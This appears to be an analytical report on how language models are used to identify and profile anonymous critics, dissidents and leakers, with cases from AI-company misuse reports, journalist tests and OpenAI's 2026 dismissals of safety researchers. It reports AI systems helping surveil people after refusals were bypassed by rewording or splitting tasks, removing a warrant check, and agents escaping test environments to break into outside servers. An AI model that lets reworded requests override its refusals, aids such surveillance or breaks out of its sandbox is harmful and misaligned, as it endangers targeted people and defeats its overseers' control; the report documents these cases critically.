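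Prosecutors have used evidence about writing style in serious cases. Smithsonian's *How Did Computers Uncover J.K. Rowling's Pseudonym?* mentions a man convicted of murder after a style analysis linked him to messages painted at the crime scene. In court, the defence can challenge the choice of suspects and the method's error rate. But an employer can act on a model's answer without disclosing it, so the employee may never learn that the action was based on a style comparison.

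An employer can also use a weak match to get a confession. The *Sunday Times* used a comparison that Juola would not call proof to question Rowling's agent directly, and Rowling confirmed the story within a day. An employee who wrote the complaint might also confess when asked. An employee who did not write it can deny it but has no way to prove that somebody else did.

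## Surveillance misuse that AI companies have reported

An employer who questions a suspect because a model matched their writing style has no reason to publicise it, but AI companies can see what customers ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed report so far and covers accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Its surveillance cases involve government bodies, their contractors and commercial spyware firms. Companies and individuals could copy some of the methods, although punishment by a state is not itself private retaliation.

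A month later, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, analysed the cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). They concentrate on governments that intimidate critics living abroad. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), which summarises their commentary, they value the operational detail because earlier warnings mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do.

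### A refusal that did not last

Anthropic linked three operations to local police and state security bodies in China. The operations carried out "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user, apparently a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly stability report, and Claude refused. When the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The recommended measures included coercive questioning, close monitoring, and stopping people before they could file an official grievance.

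In another operation, a state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It turned the method into a manual for colleagues, which included an instruction for Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked unevenly, and that in one of the three operations Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

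A separate case involved Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region of China. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups with other tools and gave them to Claude, which matched identities across platforms and profiled people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble or separation from their families. Claude also helped the user, who knew no Arabic, recruit informants in Syria. It drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they came in, and checked the deception for mistakes.

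The same user planned a campaign against journalists at the *Uyghur Post*, an exile publication. The campaign would have used mass complaints to social media platforms, accusations that the journalists were a foreign front, and networks of automated accounts. Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas, but it helped with detailed plans to suppress Uyghur media abroad. There is no evidence that anyone carried out the plans.

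In both cases Claude refused some of the most blatant requests but helped with much of the surrounding work. It also refused two Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but wrote many of their surveillance tools, including one for de-anonymizing users of a messaging service. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who was building malware, but the user had more success after splitting the work into small tasks. Lermen and colleagues had predicted that splitting up tasks would also make refusals less effective against de-anonymization.

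### A surveillance system that outlived the ban

According to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and flag people who use encryption. A language model writes an intelligence file on any phone number an officer enters, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from that component.

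Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the use of Claude to build the software but did not affect the finished system. The system's files are written by a different model that runs on computers in Mali, so its requests never pass through Anthropic's servers and the company cannot shut it down. When a provider hosts the model, a ban stops the service at once, but the user can try again under another name, as a propagandist in Bangladesh did by rotating through 29 Claude accounts.

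A private retaliator can also run a model locally, but this reduces accuracy more for some searches than for others. Downloadable models were among the best at re-identifying the people in Wen and Li's simulated interviews, but the one that Desai and colleagues tried on anonymous peer reviews did far worse than Claude Fable 5.2. AI companies' bans and refusals could therefore give more protection to people who can be identified only by their writing style than to people who have described their careers.

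People who misuse a hosted model also risk exposure, because the provider may keep a record of their requests. Several of the Iranian propagandists Anthropic banned had hidden their location but then told Claude their institutions and roles.

### What happened after the profiling

Pundyk and colleagues note that Anthropic's evidence does not show that any of this reconnaissance led to physical attacks. The question remains open because Anthropic can see what users ask Claude but seldom what they do with the answers. In the case of S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor, Anthropic found a pilot project that sorted people in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning. It also found more than 255 fake accounts, but no sign that anyone had used them against real targets.

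Anthropic's cases don't show how common such misuse is. The company chose the most notable and novel ones, and the Citizen Lab researchers note that they reflect what one company could detect over a short period. The researchers think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may encounter similar operations, but without standard reporting, nobody outside the companies can compare them.

### What a private retaliator could copy

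The saving in labour applies most directly to private retaliation. A Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups once needed several teams of analysts. Anthropic reports that the unit now runs as a single office and uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One of the Iranian units had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to watch. A company with critics in several countries could buy the same AI reading and translation, which would lower the cost of the search (*c* in the cost model).

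Companies could also use contractors. S2T is a private firm, and the contractor in the Uyghur case drafted brochures offering surveillance platforms to Chinese government offices. An Istanbul company sold access to a platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts and produced dossiers with invented allegations against a Malaysian opposition politician and civil society groups. A vendor can spread the cost of its software over many customers. Using a vendor also puts some distance between the customer and the harm, as eBay's security department did for the executives above it. However, Anthropic's evidence on customers concerns governments and politics, and includes no company that bought such a service for use against its own critics.

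In a case that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the user compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. The same operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front charity that copied the identity of a real Swiss organization. A rich company could do all of this, since none of it required state powers.

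Other methods do need state powers. The contractor looked for Uyghurs with relatives still in Xinjiang, and pressuring people through those relatives works only with the help of China's domestic security services. The Malian platform depends on access to phone networks and the national biometric registry. An employer can't summon a critic for interrogation, but it can dismiss one who works for it, and it holds records on its staff that outsiders don't have.

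Governments also face less risk of punishment than companies do. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) quotes Anstis and Michaelsen on the legal obstacles victims face, including immunity doctrines and territorial limits to jurisdiction. eBay had no such immunity, and eBay staff went to prison. The cost model's *K*, the cost of punishing a critic, is therefore higher for a company than for a foreign government.

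A private group can avoid part of that cost by passing names to a government. The Nation (2025) reports that when US officials targeted 100 foreign students for possible deportation, they took information on more than 75 of them from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles activists. The magazine does not attribute the profiles to AI, but the case shows how private identification can lead to a punishment only a state can impose.

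### Meta's Muse and the accounts it linked

Ordinary users can also find people with Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, books travel and shops for them. Meta launched it in September 2026. *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (Antipov, 2026) describes a two-day test in which journalists asked Muse to find members of sensitive groups, such as Iranian dissidents, election workers and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request, sometimes adding a full name or employer from a web search.

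The journalists also tested Muse on obscure and pseudonymous accounts. It named a person whose identity news reports had withheld for fear of harassment. It linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner, and it used a username and public web pages to match a private Instagram profile to a real person. Neither these successes nor the lists come with a count of failures, so they cannot be used to estimate precision or recall. A person whom Muse wrongly lists as a dissident could still face the consequences.

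Muse sometimes refused because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but slightly rewording the request got around the refusal, and in several tests repeating the same request was enough. Meta's terms forbid using its AI for surveillance, but Muse's technical safeguards mostly protect the owner's data and do little for the strangers the owner searches for.

Unlike other assistants, Muse has access to posts on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta does not let outside developers search freely. Lermen and colleagues recommended limits on bulk downloads, but these can't stop a search that the platform itself provides. Someone who wants to retaliate can use that search instead of collecting the accounts themselves.

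*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) tested ChatGPT with requests for automated surveillance, including monitoring workplace messages and de-anonymizing activists. In one answer, ChatGPT designed a system that would monitor journalists and activists on social media, compare flagged posts with a database of known associates, and recommend a follow-up for each person. Nobody ran the system on real targets.

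### What a dossier adds

A retaliator who already knows a person's name can use an agent to learn more about them. The dossier study by Paleka and colleagues gives the best measure of how well this works. According to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, the study had three private detectives and the agent answer 88 questions about seven volunteers. The detectives spent about four hours per case and got 55% right, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched their accuracy for $16 and got 78% right for $70.

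Each correct answer cost about $41 from the detectives and $2.30 from the cheaper agent. The extra answers the agent found with the larger budget cost about $19 each, less than half the detectives' average. The detectives were at a disadvantage in the test because they could not interview witnesses or visit places.

Some of the dossiers also linked anonymous profiles to the volunteers, so they could help an employer identify critics as well as punish them. If five employees fit an anonymized interview equally well, an employer could investigate all five for $500, at about $100 a dossier, and look for details that show which one was interviewed. Doing the same for 1,000 staff would cost $100,000, which would rarely be worth spending to identify a critic.

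Antipov reports that almost 97% of the volunteers who reviewed their dossiers found at least one mistake, although a close check of 20 dossiers found only about 3% of the claims to be false. In one dossier, the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for that of the volunteer's sister. In another, it cast unfounded doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements. An employer who relied on the second mistake could lose money, but someone who only wants to humiliate a critic could publish it anyway.

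### The missing private cases

None of these sources describes a confirmed case in which a private person or company used a language model to find an anonymous critic and then punished them. The nearest example in Anthropic's account is an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operation used Claude to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from nearly 52,000 messages, and to impersonate a real activist in conversations with his contacts. The group wanted to recruit and persuade people, and Anthropic reports no punishment of critics.

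Perhaps few such cases have happened, because the tools are new and many retaliators already know their critic's name or have only a few suspects. But a case would also be hard to confirm. A search of public posts gives the target no warning, and a manager can blame a dismissal on performance. A critic who complains has to admit writing the posts, which confirms the match for an employer who was only guessing. Someone the model named by mistake may not even know the criticism exists.

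AI companies are unlikely to fill the gap. Pundyk and colleagues recommend that they look for combinations of activity, such as social media monitoring combined with location tracking and the inference of political views. That might expose a government office but would miss a manager who pastes in one hostile review and asks who wrote it. The researchers also want companies to warn the communities that these operations target, as Google and Apple warn their own users about state-backed attacks. But the target of a search through an AI service may not be its customer, and warning a community does not help a single anonymous reviewer. By 8 November, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI to the commentary.

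The lack of confirmed cases proves little, as some invented figures show. If one victim in ten suspects an AI search, three in ten of those complain formally, and one complaint in ten uncovers the search record, then about three of every 1,000 cases would be confirmed. With 200 cases, the most likely number of confirmed cases is zero.

Confirmation also takes time and evidence. The British regulators published their findings on Barclays two years after its search, and a rented car led the police to eBay's team. Someone who could search alone, without a car or a postal inspector's help, would leave investigators much less to trace.

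## How OpenAI searches for leakers, and its 2026 dismissal of three safety researchers

An employer can do most of the search for a leaker itself, using records that its staff create as they work. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI uses a language model for such searches, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read the company's documents and its employees' emails and Slack messages. The model finds files and chat channels that contain the published facts and lists who had access to them, which suggests possible sources.

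It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, or what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder points to an internal agent OpenAI engineers had recently described that analyses company data for employees and can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs. The security team could use that agent to look for leakers, but nobody has confirmed that it does.

A single unnamed source is weak evidence of how often OpenAI runs such searches. The method is plausible, because any company that keeps its documents and messages online could build something similar.

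### Why an employer's search is easier than a stranger's

An employer trying to identify who leaked a fact to a reporter has more to work with than a stranger, who has little beyond the article. The employer has a staff list and an access log, which records who opened which file or channel and when. It can also question the people it suspects.

The employer is far more likely to have its target in the candidate pool than someone running a mass search for pseudonymous accounts on a public forum, where precision collapses if most targets have no match. Anyone who knows an unpublished internal fact must have got it, directly or indirectly, from inside the company. The leaker could still be a former employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator, who may not be on the staff list.

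Companies had access logs long before language models, but working out which files to check was slow. Reporters seldom copy documents word for word, and the same fact may be worded differently in a slide deck, meeting minutes and a chat thread. A search for the article's wording can miss all three, while a language model can recognise a paraphrase. In the cost model, this lowers *c*, the cost of the search. It has less effect on *q*, the chance of naming the right person, which depends on how many people read the same files.

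Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and an article contains three facts, each from a different file that 5% of the staff, or 200 people, have opened. If opening one file made nobody more or less likely to open another, the chance that a given employee had opened all three would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Among 4,000 employees, an average of 0.5 would have opened all three by chance. A leaker who had opened them would be the only employee to have done so about 61% of the time.

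In practice, teams share files. Suppose instead that all three files belong to one project with 250 staff, each of whom has a 70% chance of having opened any given project file. Each file then has about 175 readers from the project, and 25 people from elsewhere in the company bring its total back to 200. A project member has a 34% chance of having opened all three files (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so about 85 innocent colleagues would be on the list with the leaker.

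The table compares these cases with two in which the article contains a fourth fact. The table assumes that the leaker opened every file and that the company picks one name from the list at random.

| Files that held the leaked facts | Other staff who opened all of them, on average | Chance of picking the leaker |
|---|---|---|
| Three, opened independently | 0.5 | 79% |
| Three from one project | 85 | 1.2% |
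| Four from one project | 60 | 1.7% |
| Three from one project and one unrelated | 4 | 23% |

The hypothetical company in the cost model needed 73% precision before punishing anyone, and only the unrealistic case of independent access exceeds that. A fourth fact from the same project barely narrows the list, but one from an unrelated file removes 95% of the innocent names. An insider who tells a reporter about two unconnected matters is therefore much easier to find than one who says a great deal about a single project.

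The list can also omit the leaker, who may have heard the facts in a meeting and never opened the files. Or the reporter may have had three sources, each with one fact. Even if employees opened each file independently of the others, there would then be a 39% chance that at least one uninvolved employee had opened all three, and that person could look like the only suspect. OpenAI's system may list only who had permission to open a file, and that list would be longer than a list of those who opened it.

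An employer with 86 names can still narrow the list by reading everyone's emails, interviewing the most likely suspects and asking to see their phones.

### The recording device in the conference room

A criminal case from October 2026 gives a more detailed picture of OpenAI's security team at work. The case concerns alleged spying, not whistleblowing, and the accusation has not yet been proved in court. *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the US Justice Department's account.

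Prosecutors say that on or about 28 September an OpenAI engineer plugged a small recorder, hidden in toilet paper, into the back of a television in a conference room where staff discussed confidential research and strategy. The security team found it in a sweep two days later. Camera footage showed the engineer near the room when he had no work reason to be there. On 5 October the team photographed him returning and apparently trying to retrieve the device, and a search of his bag turned up a second, similar recorder. He was arrested on 9 October. Prosecutors have not disclosed a motive.

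OpenAI said it had used its models to "understand the device and where it had come from". Dellinger doubts the models helped much, since the cameras, the bag search and the attempt to retrieve the recorder look like ordinary detective work. The company has not published enough detail to show how much they helped. Identifying a device is also a different task from identifying a person.

The engineer's own use of AI left clearer evidence. Prosecutors cited questions he had asked a chatbot, which they did not name, about building a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypting its memory card. A whistleblower who asks a chatbot to help draft a complaint, or to remove identifying details from one, may leave a similar record. If the whistleblower works at an AI company and uses its chatbot, the employer may hold that record.

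The evidence against the engineer also differed from an access log. A camera can record somebody trying to retrieve a hidden device, but a log of opened files shows only that a person had the opportunity to leak, as many employees do every day in their jobs.

### Three dismissals and a disputed reason

While the recorder case was unfolding, OpenAI was already investigating a suspected leak. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model, and OpenAI reportedly set out to trace the article's source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to people. Safety researchers call the ability to follow that reasoning monitorability, and they rely on it to catch misbehaving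 models.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July. Its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

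All three researchers had posted about AI safety under their own names in the weeks before their dismissal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so.

OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In its first report, the *Wall Street Journal* said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. A week later, OpenAI referred publicly to a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers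 over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI has never said publicly which information it means, who received it or which rule the sharing broke. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not link the dismissals to Hugging Face or to communication with METR. That fits poorly with Korbak's account, in which OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

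Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three OpenAI bodies that oversee safety. They deny being the source of the Astra article and write that they do not know who was. They add that they had no reason to leak the information, because the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that people cannot monitor.

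Each of them faced a different accusation. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to access it for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

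Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organizations. The letter says he checked with his managers, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.

Both sides agree that outsiders received some material, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the rules allowed the researchers to share it. On Korbak's contact with METR, the letter concedes that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and claims that he made every effort to follow them "as they then stood". OpenAI may be right about a written rule, and the researchers may be right about what everybody had been doing. An outsider would need the rule, its date and the shared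 material to judge, and OpenAI has published none of them.

### How OpenAI investigated them

The fullest account of the investigation comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported by Free Press Journal. In September the security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Greenblatt.

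Disappearing messages delete themselves after a set time, so someone who sees the setting can tell that a conversation took place but cannot read the deleted messages. People may use the setting to leak or out of ordinary caution, so it is weak evidence of leaking unless leakers use it much more than other people do. An employer may still treat it as a sign of guilt. An employee who turned it on to protect a legitimate conversation would also have lost messages that might have cleared them.

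No published account says that OpenAI used AI to identify the three. The February report about the special version of ChatGPT came out seven months earlier and does not mention them. OpenAI has not explained how it came to suspect them, but it did not need a sophisticated search. It had assigned Korbak to talk to METR, Balesni's managers knew about his outside work, and Wang reported the email herself.

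It is also uncertain whether the investigation found the source of the Astra article. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being that source. If they were not, the company's search for the source led it to dismiss three other people for something else.

A wide search makes this outcome more likely. In the invented example, 86 people had opened all three files. If one in five had broken some information rule in the past year, investigating all 86 would identify about 17 employees with violations, whether or not it found the leaker. A search that names the wrong person is a failure in the cost model, but it may still give an employer a reason it wanted for dismissing somebody. An employee who had nothing to do with the leak could lose their job over an old mistake. An employer could also punish an actual whistleblower while truthfully citing an unrelated violation.

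### The letter from Congress

Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. According to Constantin, they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

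The lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers, and the researchers do not appear to have sued. The day before the dismissals, the *Washington Post* reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry's scope is unclear, and nothing connects it to the three researchers.

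The word "whistleblowers" may not fit everyone involved. Talking to an evaluator the company hired is normally just work, and the researchers describe their contacts as part of their jobs rather than as whistleblowing. If that is true, whistleblower protection laws may be a poor fit for them, but the dismissals could still discourage other employees from reporting a danger.

### The dismissals of 2024

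OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner had been on a team studying how to control much more capable AI systems. He was an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

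In *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, The Decoder could not establish what either man was supposed to have leaked. It speculated about a link to a known leak about a reasoning project because the two men's work fitted the subject. Like an access log, this is weak evidence because it must have fitted many people at the company. Aschenbrenner later disputed the charge and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

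His case resembles the 2026 cases. In each, OpenAI alleged that a safety researcher had shared too much, the researcher described normal collaboration with outside experts, and the public never saw the material. Two episodes in two and a half years are too few to show that OpenAI singles out safety staff, who may also be more likely than other employees to talk to outside researchers. But Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances, and that she feared they would not be the last.

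### Secrecy and the colleagues who stayed

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its information. Rivals and foreign governments would pay a great deal for the design of a leading AI model, and the recorder in the conference room suggests that the threat is real. Secrecy can also serve safety. The three researchers complained that the Astra leak had undermined their work on limiting designs that people cannot monitor, perhaps because rivals who hear of a technique that improves performance will want to copy it. Evaluators such as METR also need to keep secrets, or companies will stop giving them access.

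But dismissing safety staff also cuts off information that only insiders have. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need close contact with outside experts to work out what to do about them. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Nineteen days later, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact. The researchers fear that the company will use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors can see.

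They also write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has measured the effect. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so if OpenAI had wanted to punish open criticism, it could have chosen from hundreds of other people. This makes it less likely that the three lost their jobs for their public posts, but it doesn't help much in judging whether their private contacts with outside organizations were the reason.

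Colleagues will judge their own risk by comparing themselves with the people who were dismissed. At a hypothetical company with 4,000 staff, 30 of whom regularly talk to outside evaluators, dismissing three of those 30 affects fewer than one in a thousand employees but one in ten of those who talk to evaluators. The most frightened employees may therefore be the ones whose contacts matter most to outside oversight.

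OpenAI has named only broad categories of reasons for the dismissals, which probably widens their effect on other employees. If employees knew that a dismissal followed from, say, sending a particular document to a rival, they could avoid doing that and carry on with everything else. Without that detail, a cautious employee may also give up conversations that are still allowed. The company may have legal reasons to stay silent about individuals, but those would not stop it from publishing general rules. The researchers asked it to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which would take little effort and would also make its secrecy rules easier to enforce.

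Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. The facts are disputed, so the dismissals are an uncertain example. But the argument holds even if OpenAI behaved properly, because the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment, and nobody outside it has checked any of those steps.

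The leak search raises the same concern, because a model that matches an article to files and readers can identify someone who told a reporter about a danger managers had ignored as easily as someone who sold a product plan. The two cases differ in what the article revealed, and a person has to judge that before the search begins.

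## Named and anonymous disclosures about AI companies

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over outside contacts, many of which it knew about. Other insiders at AI companies have gone to reporters, regulators or the public, and many withheld their names. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises such people confidentially, has published a collection of 22 cases, of which six involve named people and 16 rely on anonymous sources.

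### How AIWI counts its cases

AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies, and has so far published those that concern AI safety or the leading AI developers. The six named whistleblowers are Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, Frances Haugen at Facebook, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Shane Jones at Microsoft and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. Four first complained internally, all six eventually went public, and five also went to regulators or legislators.

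AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, which AIWI selected from 30 it had tracked. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), two Meta and one Anthropic. AIWI's summary lists six for OpenAI and five for xAI, which doesn't match its case list. The number of insiders per case ranges from one to more than 30, and most of them went to the press.

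The anonymous cases here are news stories with unnamed sources, who are not always whistleblowers. The story about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon relied on six people, some of them senior government officials. The story about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics relied partly on nonprofit leaders who gave their names. AIWI notes that it lists more anonymous cases from one year than named cases from almost a decade, but it chose both sets from longer lists, so the comparison is weak evidence that insiders have become more secretive.

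AIWI also finds that all six named cases had some effect on the company. Disclosures that achieve nothing are less likely to become known, so this finding is a poor guide to whether a future insider's disclosure will have an effect.

AIWI's claims about what the anonymous disclosures led to vary in strength. It did not ask any of the companies to confirm its accounts, and it often treats events that followed a story as its consequences. For example, it notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after a February 2026 article about sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. But it also says that a September 2025 article had triggered a criminal investigation in France, so the February article is unlikely to have caused the raid by itself. One consequence AIWI lists for the story about OpenAI's search for leakers is that AIWI itself cited the story in arguing for better legal protection.

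### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. According to the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

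Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI. Signing the posts let readers check where he had worked, and he could point out that he would no longer gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

Coxon revealed no secret document, so Anthropic had no leak to investigate. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He had already given up his job and shares, the things an employer could most easily have taken away. Because the posts were so widely read, silencing him would also have brought little benefit (*B* in the cost model), except as a warning to colleagues. A lawsuit or an industry blacklist remained possible, but Anthropic does not appear to have retaliated.

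Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's reply was in one respect riskier than the statement he agreed with, because he could still lose his job.

Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development should slow down (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators with opposing views on AI behind one bill. The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but there was already other cause for alarm, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into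 real computer systems.

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear. According to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026), he testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena. Coxon told the council that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

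One of the ten bills the council was considering, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay after a reported violation. That would compensate people who lose their income by speaking out, as Coxon did, but his general warning might not have qualified because he did not report a violation.

Employees who leave a company may still be barred from criticizing it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook (now Meta), had signed an agreement not to disparage the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, cites a British member of parliament who said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for every breach of an order Meta had obtained. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

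### The Meta chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document, about 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed "sensual" conversations with children, and false medical information if it carried a disclaimer. According to AIWI, the source was an anonymous Meta employee, and Meta's legal and engineering departments and chief ethicist had approved the rules.

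This is one of the best-documented effects in the collection because Meta confirmed that the document was real. Reuters reported that Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. AIWI reports that 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and that the Senate opened an investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry the following month, but the inquiry covered seven companies and AI companions in general, so the Meta document was probably only one of the reasons for it.

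Coxon's warning depended on who he was, but readers did not need to trust the source of the Meta disclosure once the company had admitted that the document was genuine. Comparing writing styles would not have helped to find the source, because it could identify only the Meta staff who drafted the rules. Meta also did not need a language model to find the file that matched the article.

The company's obvious lead was the access log, but many people have legitimate reasons to read rules that several departments approve. A record of someone printing or exporting the whole file could shorten the list of suspects considerably.

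### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would also support open criticism by staff, and would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The letter followed a dispute over OpenAI's exit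 agreements, which had put former employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company.

Six of the 13 withheld their names. They included four of the five who still worked at one of the companies, all four at OpenAI, and two of the eight who had left. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people fear retaliation most while they have a job to lose.

AIWI credits the letter and Kokotajlo with influencing SB 53, a California law on AI safety that includes whistleblower protections. AIWI counts this as one of only two named cases that significantly influenced new legislation.

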